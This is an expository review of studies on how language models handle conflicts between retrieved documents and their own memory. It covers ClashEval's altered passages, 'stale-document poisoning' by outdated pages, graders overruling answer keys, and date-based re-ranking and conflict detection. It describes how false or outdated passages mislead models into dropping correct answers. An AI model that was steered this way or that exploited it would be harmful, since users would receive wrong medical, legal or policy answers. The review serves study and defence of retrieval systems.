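ClashEval used GPT-4o to write more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, based on real pages from a drug reference site, the Associated Press and Wikipedia. It then altered the answer in each passage by varying amounts. It multiplied doses, records and news figures by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names and places at three levels. Bob Green might become Rob Greene (slight), Bilgorn Grevalle (significant) or Blob Lawnface (comical).

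Six models answered each question with and without a passage. The table gives the results for questions on which either the passage or the model's memory was right, but not both. The remaining answers matched neither source.

| Model | Memory right: kept it | Memory right: adopted the false passage | Passage right: adopted it | Passage right: kept the false memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
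| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

The paper's best-known figure, that models override their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, applies only to the two OpenAI models. General ability was a poor predictor of how well a model resisted false passages. GPT-4o led a popular chatbot ranking at the time but adopted them about twice as often as Claude Opus.

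All six models accepted false passages far more often than they rejected true ones. Wu and colleagues caution that they deliberately filled the test with errors, so these rates don't show how often deployed assistants make mistakes.

### Plausible errors and confident memories

The further an altered value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It still answered 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but it switched to 45 mg when the passage gave that value. The model therefore best resists errors that a person would also notice.

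Outdated values are often closer to the truth than the altered values ClashEval tested. The smallest change ClashEval made to a dose, record or news figure was 20%, while the New York chatbot's outdated minimum wage of $15 was only 6% below the correct $16.

Wu and colleagues also found that models adopted a passage less often when they were more confident in the answer they had given without it. The researchers measured confidence by averaging the probabilities the model calculated for each token, or short piece of text, in that answer. A 10-point rise in this average lowered adoption by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

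Models can be harder to correct on facts they are uncertain about. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments on what it calls intra-memory conflict, which arises when the training data contains contradictory versions of a fact. The researchers measured this conflict by how much a model's answers varied in meaning. When a fact had more of it, the model's answer was harder to change by supplying a passage. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) notes that these experiments used real-world conflicts instead of invented ones.

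The two findings may be compatible, because a model can be unsure for different reasons. It may have learned almost nothing about a subject, so it has little knowledge that could conflict with a passage, or it may have learned several conflicting answers. The training data could contain many versions of a college fee that changes every year, so a model might be less likely to accept the fee on a current page than ClashEval suggests.

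Operators can use instructions to influence how often a model adopts what a passage says. Wu and colleagues tried a strict prompt that told the model to use only the passage and a loose one that told it to use reasonable judgment. With the loose prompt, the model adopted passages less often, and its confidence had more effect on whether it did.

A strict instruction can almost completely stop a model from answering from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the supplied text and given three true passages on unrelated subjects. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer about 84% of the same questions when asked without any passages. Such an instruction suits questions about a shop's own returns policy, but it also leaves the model with nothing to check a false passage against.

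When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to each altered passage, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 38% of the time, down from 58%. Claude Opus adopted it 24% of the time, down from 29%, but it also used correct passages less often, down from 90% to 78%.

### Comparing probabilities

Wu and colleagues also tried a simple correction. The system generates one answer with the passage and one without it, then keeps whichever has the higher average token probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%.

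A model gives a high probability to almost any answer it copies from a text, so comparing raw probabilities favours the passage. A calibrated version of the correction therefore compares how each answer ranks among others of its kind. Suppose a remembered answer has a probability of 0.80, higher than 90% of the model's other remembered answers, while the answer from the passage has a probability of 0.97, higher than only 40% of its other answers from passages. The calibrated version keeps the remembered answer. This version raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.4%.

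The gain came with more rejections of correct passages. GPT-4o's adoption of false passages fell from 61% to 21%, but its rejection of correct ones rose from 4% to 17%. Llama-3's rejection of correct passages rose from 4% to 38%. These percentages use the same scale as the table above. The paper's own percentages are half as large because it reports both kinds of error as shares of all conflicts.

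### Newer models

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, use the term context compliance for cases where a retrieved passage determines the answer even though it conflicts with the model's memory. They prepared 2,250 questions, each with an original and an altered passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84.9% correctly with the original passages and 63.0% with the altered ones. Three Claude models from the 4.5 and 4.6 generations scored between 76% and 79% with the altered passages. The comparison may favor Claude, because Gemini wrote the alterations and may have been more easily misled by its own text.

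The 63% is also a poor measure of how often Gemini resisted false text. Without any passage it answered only 44.7% of the questions correctly, so the altered passages must have helped on balance. Chen and colleagues point out that many of these passages still contained other evidence for the right answer.

Their harshest test gave the model a common misconception as its only passage, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The model answered 15.0% of the 500 questions correctly. They did not measure how many of these questions it could answer without a passage, so the figure doesn't show how often the misconceptions led it to get wrong what it would otherwise have got right.

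An instruction to use the passage but override it when it conflicted with established facts raised Gemini's score on the altered passages from 63.0% to 73.5%. Almost all the gain came from swapped names and logical contradictions. On passages with altered dates or times, the score rose only from 68.8% to 70.0%, which is within the margin of error. Such an instruction may therefore do little for an assistant whose main problem is old dates.

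Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested Qwen3.5, a recent open-weight model, on facts from the public database Wikidata. They told it that neither the supplied facts nor its own knowledge was automatically authoritative. Even so, when the supplied facts were false, it correctly answered only 8.2% of the questions it could answer correctly by itself.

Users can also supply false information. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models multiple-choice questions along with a statement from a user, a document or both. Each model answered two sets of questions, and the document had more influence than the user in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. The later stages of training, which turn a raw model into an assistant, strengthened this preference for documents.

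Li and colleagues describe most of the models as "impressionable". When a model's own answer was wrong, it accepted a correct statement 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and the set of questions. Models kept a correct answer only 31% to 41% of the time when given a false statement. The statements were short and contained little evidence, so the models had little basis for telling true from false. When the wording was more natural, statements from users and documents swayed the models almost equally. A customer who confidently misquotes a shop's policy could therefore sway an assistant almost as much as an outdated page does.

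Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference. If models treat a company's own pages the same way, they could follow an old rule that still appears in a gift guide and two FAQs instead of the current rule, which appears on only one page.

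### Graders that overrule the answer key

Developers and researchers often use one model to grade another's answers. The grader receives a question, an answer key and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate answer matches the key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders follow the key when it contradicts their memory.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the correct answer in an answer key with a false one and wrote a candidate answer that matched it. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The altered key and the candidate answer both gave Bing Russell, an actor. The model grading the answer should have marked it correct, but marked it wrong because the real answer is Shere Khan.

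The table shows how often three OpenAI models accepted a candidate that matched the altered key on questions from a general-knowledge collection. An altered key is either random, meaning another answer of the same type (any other person, for example), or plausible, meaning an answer that could be right.

| Grader | Random key | Plausible key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 80.7% |
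| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 99.6% |

When Lee and colleagues altered the key to match a false answer that the grader believed, the problem almost disappeared. The graders could therefore follow the procedure, but failed when the key contradicted their memory. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the key reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Asking it to reason step by step made it grade less accurately with random keys on three of the four question sets, because the reasoning gave it a chance to recall the real answer.

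The weakness seems much smaller in newer models, at least for short factual answers. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 followed the key almost every time. Their conclusion that greater capability does not remove the weakness does hold for model size in those tests.

In ClashEval, GPT-4o usually followed a false document over its own correct memory, but as a grader it usually rejected a random answer key. ClashEval's passages were real articles, and many of the altered values were believable. An answer key is a name with no supporting text, and a random one is often absurd. This difference explains GPT-4o's results, and also why models resisted swapped names but accepted Xie and colleagues' coherent passages.

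An operator could have this problem if it uses an older model to check its assistant's replies against the reference documents. If a shop has a 400-day return window, for example, the older model might mark a correct reply wrong because it encountered no such policy in training.

### Rejecting correct text

A model may also reject a correct retrieved passage, for example because it describes an event that happened after the model's training ended. ClashEval suggests that new information alone rarely causes a model to do this. Its news questions came from articles that appeared in March 2024. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of them correctly from memory and 97.1% when given the right article.

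Most of those questions asked for a number in a news story, about which the model had no firm belief. The risk is probably greater when a model learned an answer that was correct at the time but has since changed. Lee and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, because graders overruled the key less often on fast-changing facts than on permanent ones, but the research on intra-memory conflict suggests that the risk is greater for facts that change.

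Confirmation bias could lead a model to reject a correct page even when the search finds it. Suppose the lamp shop's index holds both the new page, which gives 30 days, and the old one, which gives 60, and the model also learned 60 from its training data. Because the old page matches what the model learned, the model may answer 60.

A model that reasons about its sources can make the same mistake. In one of Pham Van and Tran's tests, the supplied facts listed a George Washington among the children of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. Qwen3.5 listed other children from memory, found no prominent one called George Washington, and correctly treated the entry as a possible error. But the same reasoning could lead it to reject a document that correctly names a college president appointed last month.

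Measures that protect a model from false passages also tend to make it worse at using correct ones. Chen and colleagues tested a five-step procedure in which the model states both answers and examines the conflict before choosing. It raised Gemini's accuracy on altered passages to 78.1% but cut its accuracy on the original ones from 84.9% to 67.2%. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of conflicting statements. Its resistance to false statements rose from 18% to 67%, but its acceptance of correct ones fell from 92% to 65%. A later section covers systems designed to reduce this trade-off.

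### When following the document pays

Whether an assistant should follow a document depends on how often the document and the model's memory are each right. Let *d* be the probability that the document is right about a question, and *m* the probability that the model's memory is. Assume that exactly one of them is right when they disagree, and that their errors are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't change the probability of a mistake in the other.

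The document is right and memory wrong with probability *d*(1 − *m*). Memory is right and the document wrong with probability *m*(1 − *d*). Given a disagreement, the probability that the document is right is therefore

*P* = *d*(1 − *m*) / [ *d*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *d*) ]

Two sets of invented figures illustrate the result. For a well-kept page on a subject the model knows fairly well, let *d* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.80:

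*P* = 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04) ≈ 0.83

For a neglected page about a well-known law, let *d* = 0.70 and *m* = 0.95:

*P* = 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.285) ≈ 0.11

The document is the better choice whenever *d* is greater than *m*. In the second example, following the document when the two conflict would be wrong about nine times in ten, even though the document is right about most questions.

The assumptions often fail. Both sources can be wrong in different ways. If this happened 1% of the time in the first example, the chance that the document is right when the two disagree would fall from 83% to 79%. The two sources also often share errors, because the model may have learned from an earlier copy of the same page. If they gave the same wrong answer 3% of the time in the first example, the document would be right in 89% of disagreements. But comparing the sources would not catch those shared errors,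 because their answers would match.

A more serious problem is that *d* and *m* change from question to question. A model may be right about 95% of well-known laws and still be wrong about nearly every law that changed after its training. If *m* is 0.05 for those laws, the same neglected page has a 98% chance of being right when it disagrees with the model. The formula is also of little use for a document that sets a rule, because the main question then is whether the indexed copy is current.

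Pham Van and Tran generalise this reasoning with Bayes' rule. The assistant starts with the odds that the document is right and multiplies them by the strength of any evidence about the particular case. In the first example, the odds are 4.75 to 1 in the document's favour. Suppose the page has no review date, and staff have found that undated pages are ten times as common among wrong documents as among right ones. The odds fall to 0.475 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.32 that the page is right, so the assistant should no longer follow it.

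The size of a disagreement between a passage and the model's memory does not by itself show which is right. Some systems measure how far a passage shifts the model's probabilities for the next token. Pham Van and Tran point out that this measure stays the same if the two sources are swapped. When they gave a small Llama model false facts, the average shift was 0.375 where the model's own answer was right and 0.367 where it was wrong. An absurd value, such as a dose ten times too high, is more informative because it is evidence against the passage specifically.

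The experiments also show why no fixed policy suits every collection of documents. Each method's score was its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5, methods that mostly follow the supplied facts scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Astute RAG, which starts from the model's memory, scored 40 and −8. Using the midpoints of those ranges, methods that follow the facts score higher than Astute RAG once about two-thirds of the facts are right.

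This also affects how to read ClashEval's results. When Pham Van and Tran reran the test with Llama, a method that never reads the document scored highest, because 89% of the documents contained an altered answer. On the unaltered documents, it scored 53.9 points below Pham Van and Tran's own system.

The same reasoning applies to the probability correction. For GPT-4o, the calibrated version prevented 39 errors per hundred conflicts in which memory was right, and added 13 per hundred in which the document was right. If those rates held elsewhere, the correction would reduce total errors only where the document is right in fewer than about three-quarters of conflicts. In the first example, where the document is right in 83% of conflicts, it would cause a net increase of about four errors per hundred conflicts. ClashEval showed a large gain because it gave equal weight to both kinds of conflict.

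An assistant can also decline to choose. Pham Van and Tran's scoring gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one, so the assistant should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer about financial aid does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold rises to 90%, and an assistant with an 83% chance of being right should refer the student to staff.

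Operators can run past questions with and without the documents, take a sample of those where the answers differ, and have the document's owner decide which answer was right. This measures the probability directly, without estimating *d* and *m* separately or assuming that errors are independent, but it has to be repeated when the documents or the model change.

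## An experiment with documents that used to be correct

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers altered a passage to make it false. An institutional assistant is more likely to receive a document that was true when it was written. Ahmed and colleagues tested models on such documents and found that a single outdated one often made a model abandon a correct answer it had given without the document. They call this stale-document poisoning. How often it happened depended heavily on the prompt's instructions for using the document.

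*HoH* (2025) had already tested outdated documents on a much larger scale, with 96,124 question-and-answer pairs. Ahmed and colleagues count only the answers a model already had right, which separates errors caused by a document from those the model would have made anyway. They also test whether a model treats the same document differently once it no longer applies.

### The reversals

The test uses 317 reversals, in which an official source gave one answer and later replaced it with another. Of these, 87 come from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from platform policy. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed the recommendation.

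The paper includes its template but no complete item, so the item below applies the template to a legal reversal the paper describes, with invented wording for the question and answers. In *Chevron*, the US Supreme Court told judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. It overruled that decision in 2024, in *Loper Bright*.

| Part of the item | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Must a federal court accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law? |
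| Current answer | No, the court must decide for itself what the law means |
| Superseded answer | Yes, if the reading is reasonable |
| Outdated document | Retrieved documentation from 2015: accept the agency's reasonable reading |
| Current document | Retrieved documentation from 2024: use the court's own judgment |

The model first answers the question with no document. If it is correct, it answers again with the 2015 line in the prompt. If the second answer is that the court must accept the agency's reading, or is too vague to count as current, the first answer is counted as overturned by the document.

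These documents are far shorter than anything an operator would have in its index. A real guide from 2015 would probably cite *Chevron*, which a model might recognise as overruled. But the guide would also give reasons and examples, and Xie and colleagues found that models readily adopt the answer given in a detailed, coherent passage. The short format could therefore make the problem look larger or smaller than it is.

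GPT-4o graded the answers. To check its grades, two doctoral students independently labelled 200 of the answers. They agreed on 76%, and another reviewer settled the rest. GPT-4o's grades matched the final labels 92.5% of the time overall but only 84% on platform policy, so small differences between models' scores on that subject are unreliable.

### Two measures

Let *E* be the set of questions that a model answers correctly with no document. The first measure is the share of those answers that an outdated document overturns:

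*P* = (questions in *E* that the model gets wrong with the outdated document) / (all questions in *E*)

If a model answers 50 questions correctly by itself but no longer answers 20 of them correctly after reading the outdated documents, *P* is 40%. Each model has its own set *E*, so *P* is measured on partly different questions for different models.

The second measure concerns a document that the model reads at two dates, one before the document stops applying and one after. Let *R* be the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer:

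*G* = *R*(while the document applies) − *R*(after it stops applying)

A model scores 1 if it always gives the old answer while that answer is right and never gives it afterwards, and 0 if it ignores the date.

### What models remember about changed medical advice

An outdated document can only overturn an answer the model has learned, and models are less reliable on recent changes. Ahmed and colleagues tested twelve models on 33 medical reversals that happened years before the models were trained, and all but one got at least 94% right. On the 87 more recent reversals, scores ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. (The "7B" in Qwen2.5-7B means the model has 7 billion parameters.) The two sets contain different questions, so the recent ones may also be harder for other reasons.

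A model's knowledge cutoff is a poor guide to which changes it has learned. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions drawn from clinical guidelines that their publishers had revised. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff, possibly because older guidelines have had longer to spread through other texts and so appear more often in the training data. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 55% and 25%.

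The models also did poorly on questions about how advice had changed. When Guan and colleagues asked what an earlier version of a guideline had recommended, the models were 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the current version. In another test, the researchers asked models whether a recommendation held in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5's answers changed at the right point for fewer than 4% of the guidelines.

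Search tools helped less than one might expect, changing the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by between −3 and +14 percentage points. In one failure, the software found the right guideline, but a web search added other sources that conflicted with it.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, used reviews from Cochrane, which combines the results of medical studies and updates its conclusions as evidence accumulates. They found 512 questions on which the conclusion had changed, and asked eight models whether research supported the claim in each question, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. A model guessing at random among the three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time, so this result is weaker evidence of outdated memory than it seems.

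Other evidence from Vladika and colleagues is more convincing. They asked a Mistral model whether probiotics protect very premature babies from a serious bowel disease, and it answered yes, citing a Cochrane review from 2014. The 2023 version had concluded that doctors needed further large trials. They also searched the public training data of another model, OLMo 2, and found more mentions of older reviews than newer ones. Giving five of the models the first abstract from a search of PubMed, a medical database, raised their scores by 3 to 16 points out of 100, but they still made many errors.

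### How the prompt's wording changed the result

Ahmed and colleagues varied two parts of the prompt. They introduced the document either neutrally, with its year, or as the "most current" documentation. They then either told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge or gave no instruction. The table shows the share of each model's correct medical answers (51 for Qwen and 53 for Llama) that the outdated document overturned.

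| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" label | 61% | 34% |
| Instruction to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| Both | 76% | 66% |

The neutral row is the fairest measure of what these models do by default. They gave up about a third of their correct answers after seeing one line of outdated text, even though the prompt contained no instruction to trust it. In the last two rows, the models largely followed the prompt, so most of the blame for those errors belongs to whoever wrote the instruction. An operator may still have good reason to write such an instruction, for example to make sure the model follows its returns policy.

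Wrongly labeling a document "most current" is an easier mistake to avoid. The label had little effect on Llama, but Qwen lost another 12 of its 51 correct answers. Software that describes every search result as the latest version could cause the same errors.

Medicine was the worst subject for most models. With both the label and the instruction, outdated documents overturned 85% of Qwen2.5-72B's correct medical answers and 91% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but only 25% and 17% of their correct answers about software. Larger models were not consistently safer: outdated documents overturned a larger share of correct medical and legal answers for Llama's 70B version than for its 8B version, but a smaller share of correct software answers. With neutral wording, they overturned 15% to 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers outside medicine and 29% to 44% of Qwen2.5-7B's.

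Most of these models are old by now. The newest, GPT-5.5, lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers (89%), but Ahmed and colleagues do not state which prompt they used for it. Their standard test told the model to follow the document over its prior knowledge, so GPT-5.5 probably received that instruction. If so, the 89% mainly reflects how closely it followed the instruction, and it might lose far fewer answers with a neutral prompt.

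But obedience doesn't explain all the results. GPT-5.5 lost only 12 of 46 legal answers, 2 of 18 about software and 2 of 15 about platform policy. These samples are small, and Ahmed and colleagues treat them as a stress test. If the prompt was the same throughout, GPT-5.5 accepted outdated medical advice much more readily than outdated facts about software. This may be because a recommendation leaves more room for doubt than the name of a software command does, but the study did not test that explanation.

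### When the instruction helps

The same instruction was useful when the document was current. Ahmed and colleagues gave six open-weight models the current document for each of the 87 medical reversals and told them to follow it. With the documents, the models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without them, and no correct answer became wrong.

Together these results give a rough estimate of how many documents need to be current for the instruction to be worthwhile. Qwen2.5-7B answered 51 of the 87 questions correctly with no document, 86 with current documents, and about 12 with outdated ones, since it lost 39 of its 51. If a share *s* of the documents is current, the model does as well with documents as without them when

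86*s* + 12(1 − *s*) = 51

which gives *s* ≈ 0.53. The documents help Qwen if slightly more than half of them are current.

Outdated documents can do more harm to a model that answers more questions correctly without them. Suppose GPT-5.5 answered 83 of 87 questions correctly by itself, kept 9 of those correct answers when given outdated documents, and would get all 87 right with current ones. About 95% of the documents would then have to be current before they improved its answers overall. All these questions concern advice that has changed, and most of an operator's pages do not. But the estimate shows why a collection that improved an older model's answers could make a newer model's answers worse.

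### Changing only the date

An outdated document and a current one contain different text, so a model might respond to the wording instead of the age. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues used 50 reversals whose official sources state when the old rule ended. They kept the document, the question and the two possible answers the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. In the *Chevron* example, the model would read the 2015 document once as if it were 2023, when the old answer was right, and once as if it were 2025, when it was wrong.

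The test had three versions, one with dates alone, one with a sentence stating when the document stopped applying, and one with the same information in a small table. The prompt did not tell the model to follow the document. The scores are values of *G*, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Dates alone | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
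| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly from the old answer to the new one on 6 of the 50 reversals, and Llama-3.1-70B on 7. With a stated end date, Qwen made all 50 switches in both the sentence and table formats. Llama made 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can use information about validity but don't reliably infer it from dates. That is right, but in many cases the dates may not have been enough to infer it. A document from 2015 can still be valid in 2025, and nothing in the dates-only prompt shows whether it is. To answer correctly, the model would have to recall when the rule changed, and Guan and colleagues found that models rarely do. Once the prompt contains the end date, the model only has to compare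 two dates.

Operators gain little by putting a publication date on a page, but stating when its content stops applying can be enough for a large model. The smaller models often failed even when given the end date, so an operator using one should have ordinary software compare the dates and remove expired text before the page reaches the model.

A model asked to judge whether a document is current may not act on its judgment. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues showed the two smaller models old and new medical recommendations with their dates and asked whether each was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen marked 76 of the 87 outdated ones as uncertain and only one as superseded. Llama marked all 87 as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When the models then answered questions after being told to follow the document, Qwen still lost 36 of the 49 answers for which it had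 marked the document as doubtful, and Llama lost 35 of 53.

### Swapping the model's internal states

Ahmed and colleagues also looked inside the two large models to see how the date affects the answer. A language model converts each token of its prompt into a long list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, the model can update a token's list with information from the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, it uses the list for the prompt's last token to choose the next token. Researchers call these lists the model's internal states, or activations.

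Activation patching tests which of these states affect an answer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies the numbers for that detail from the first run, and pastes them into the same place in the second. The researcher changes nothing else, so if the answer changes, the pasted numbers must have caused it.

Here the detail was the date of the question. In the *Chevron* example, the researcher would copy the states for "2023" into the run dated 2025, and the model would shift back towards the old answer even though its prompt still contained the later date. Ahmed and colleagues measured the shift in logits, the raw scores a model gives possible answers before turning them into probabilities. The swap moved Llama-3.1-70B 7.82 logits towards the old answer, multiplying its odds by about 2,500, and moved Qwen2.5-72B 23.08 logits. As a check, they also swapped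 the states for the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, and the answers barely moved.

Those large shifts are less informative than they look, because the swap took place at the first layer, before the model had done much with the date. Swapping there was almost the same as typing a different date, which shifted the answers by nearly identical amounts, 7.78 and 23.07 logits.

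The more useful result shows how the effect moves through later layers to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In Llama, 75% of the effect had reached the end of the prompt by layer 39, and in Qwen, 80% had reached it by layer 63. Much of the early transfer came from attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens.

Ahmed and colleagues then found that the attention components involved in deciding whether a document still applies are also used for other comparisons. At layer 39 of Llama, the same small group of components accounted for 39% of the effect on that task, 36% on ordinary date comparisons, and 35% on deciding whether a number passes a threshold. The models appear to check a stated end date in the same way they compare other quantities, which would explain why stating one helps so much.

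This part of the study used at most 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already gave the right answer at both dates, so it shows how the models succeed but little about why they fail. In an attempt to fix failures, a fixed adjustment was added to the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B. This corrected at most 2 of 14 medical answers and 1 of 14 legal ones, no better than random adjustments of the same size.

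### Ranking documents by date

An operator can also try to keep outdated documents away from the model. A re-ranker is software that reorders search results before the model receives them. The one Ahmed and colleagues tested gives each document the score

*s* = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × *r* + 0.1 × *I*

Here *r* runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and *I* is 1 if the document contains wording about replacing another document and 0 otherwise.

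Suppose an index holds documents from 2006 to 2026. A page from 2021 has a similarity of 0.84 to the question, and its 2026 replacement has 0.80. A search by similarity alone would put the old page first. If we ignore *I*, the re-ranker gives the old page 0.42 + 0.375 = 0.795 and the new one 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90, so the new page comes first.

The index held one current and two outdated documents for each reversal. With correct dates, the re-ranker reduced wrong answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on medical and legal questions, but error rates were still between 53% and 61%. These rates appear to cover all the questions in each subject, including those the models would have missed with no document, but they are still far too high for an assistant to rely on this method alone.

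Without dates, the results ranged from 4.0 points better to 1.1 points worse, and all the differences could be due to chance. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never put the current document first, so it did worse than ordinary search. Wrong dates are easy to produce by accident. For example, Intercom's product dates a page by when it was last synced.

Other date formulas discount older documents at different rates. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) describes one that halves a document's credit for being recent every 14 days by default. That may suit news, but a two-year-old refund policy would get almost none of that credit even if it were still in force.

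Favouring recent text can also make a search worse at finding facts that don't change. An, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FRESCO*, tested re-rankers on old and new versions of Wikipedia pages. One method that favours recent documents raised the ranking score on changing facts from 62 to 78 out of 100, but cut the score on stable facts from 61 to 40. An and colleagues also searched for better instructions for a re-ranker built on a language model. With one version of the instructions, it avoided this trade-off, scoring 78 on changing facts and 61 on stable ones.

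### Publication dates and validity periods

Even when every document has an accurate publication date, the newest one can be the wrong one to use. The lamp shop's second customer ordered on 28 March, before the 30-day rule began, so the older 60-day rule applies to him. A re-ranker that favours new pages would make the AI more likely to use the 30-day rule instead.

*TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks passages by validity period. The system extracts the dates between which each clause applies, then measures the distance in time from that period to the date the question is about. The distance is zero if the date falls within the period. For an order placed on 28 March, the 60-day rule has a distance of zero and the 30-day rule, which starts on 1 April, has a distance of four days. The system combines this distance with similarity and some other date comparisons. When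 a clause has no usable dates, it uses the date someone added the document.

This method treats each clause separately because rules in the same document can apply to different periods. If a university tightens its graduation requirements but lets students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old ones, a single date for the whole page cannot represent that exception.

Nam and colleagues tested the system on 12,000 Korean questions about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. They scored the search rankings from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right documents appeared nearer the top. Ordinary keyword search scored 0.21, and their system raised this to 0.28. A stricter method that removed every document whose dates did not fit the question scored only 0.17, worse than using no dates.

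Strict filtering probably failed because of errors in the dates, since it scored 0.33 with correct dates. A wrong date can make a filter remove the right document, while a ranking formula would only move it down the list. An operator that doesn't fully trust its dates should therefore use them to rank documents, not to exclude them. A language model wrote the questions and documents for this test, and real policies may state their dates less clearly.

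### Giving the model both versions

Because old rules sometimes still apply, an operator may want the model to see the old version and the new one together. Newer models can usually tell that a rule has changed, but they don't always apply the whole change. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations, giving them the old recommendation along with evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, recognised 98% of the changes and gave a clinically correct answer 92% of the time, but fully applied only 78% of the changes.

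Models kept the old rule relatively rarely. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model that the researchers studied in most detail, did so in 5.9% of its answers. More often, a model left out part of the new rule, such as a condition on which patients should receive a treatment. Some omissions are harmless, but when two clinicians reviewed 300 answers, they judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones to be clinically wrong. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the update reduced the share of answers with outdated content to 4.3% but had no detectable effect on how often it applied the change in full. A shop's assistant could make a similar omission by quoting the 30-day limit without saying that it covers only orders from 1 April.

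End dates also have to be reliable, as they always were in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues. Real records have gaps, and an incomplete record can be worse than none. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, GPT-5.5 caught 23 of 24 citations to replaced documents when it was given no record, but only nine when it was given a record that omitted the replacements. An operator that adds end dates to its documents therefore needs someone to keep them complete.

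## Systems that detect a conflict before they answer

An operator whose documents lack reliable end dates can still use software to look for disagreements between sources. The software can compare the retrieved documents before the model writes anything, or change how the model chooses each word. Researchers can also train the model beforehand to weigh a document against what it learned in earlier training. An operator that rents a model can usually only compare documents, because the other methods need access to the model's parameters or its word-by-word scores.

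### Comparing documents in pairs

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks retrieved documents for conflicts before it answers. In the paper's example, a question about vitamin D retrieves a 2010 guideline that recommends 400 IU (international units) and a 2020 guideline that recommends 600 to 800. An ordinary assistant might blend the two without mentioning the difference.

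ConflictRAG retrieves five documents and checks all ten possible pairs for conflicts. Having a large model read ten pairs for every question is expensive, so a small classifier screens them first. It converts each document, joined to the question, into a vector, then uses the two vectors, their differences and their products to predict whether the documents conflict. If its confidence is below 0.7, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, classifies the pair instead. The classifier classifies 73% of pairs without GPT-4o-mini.

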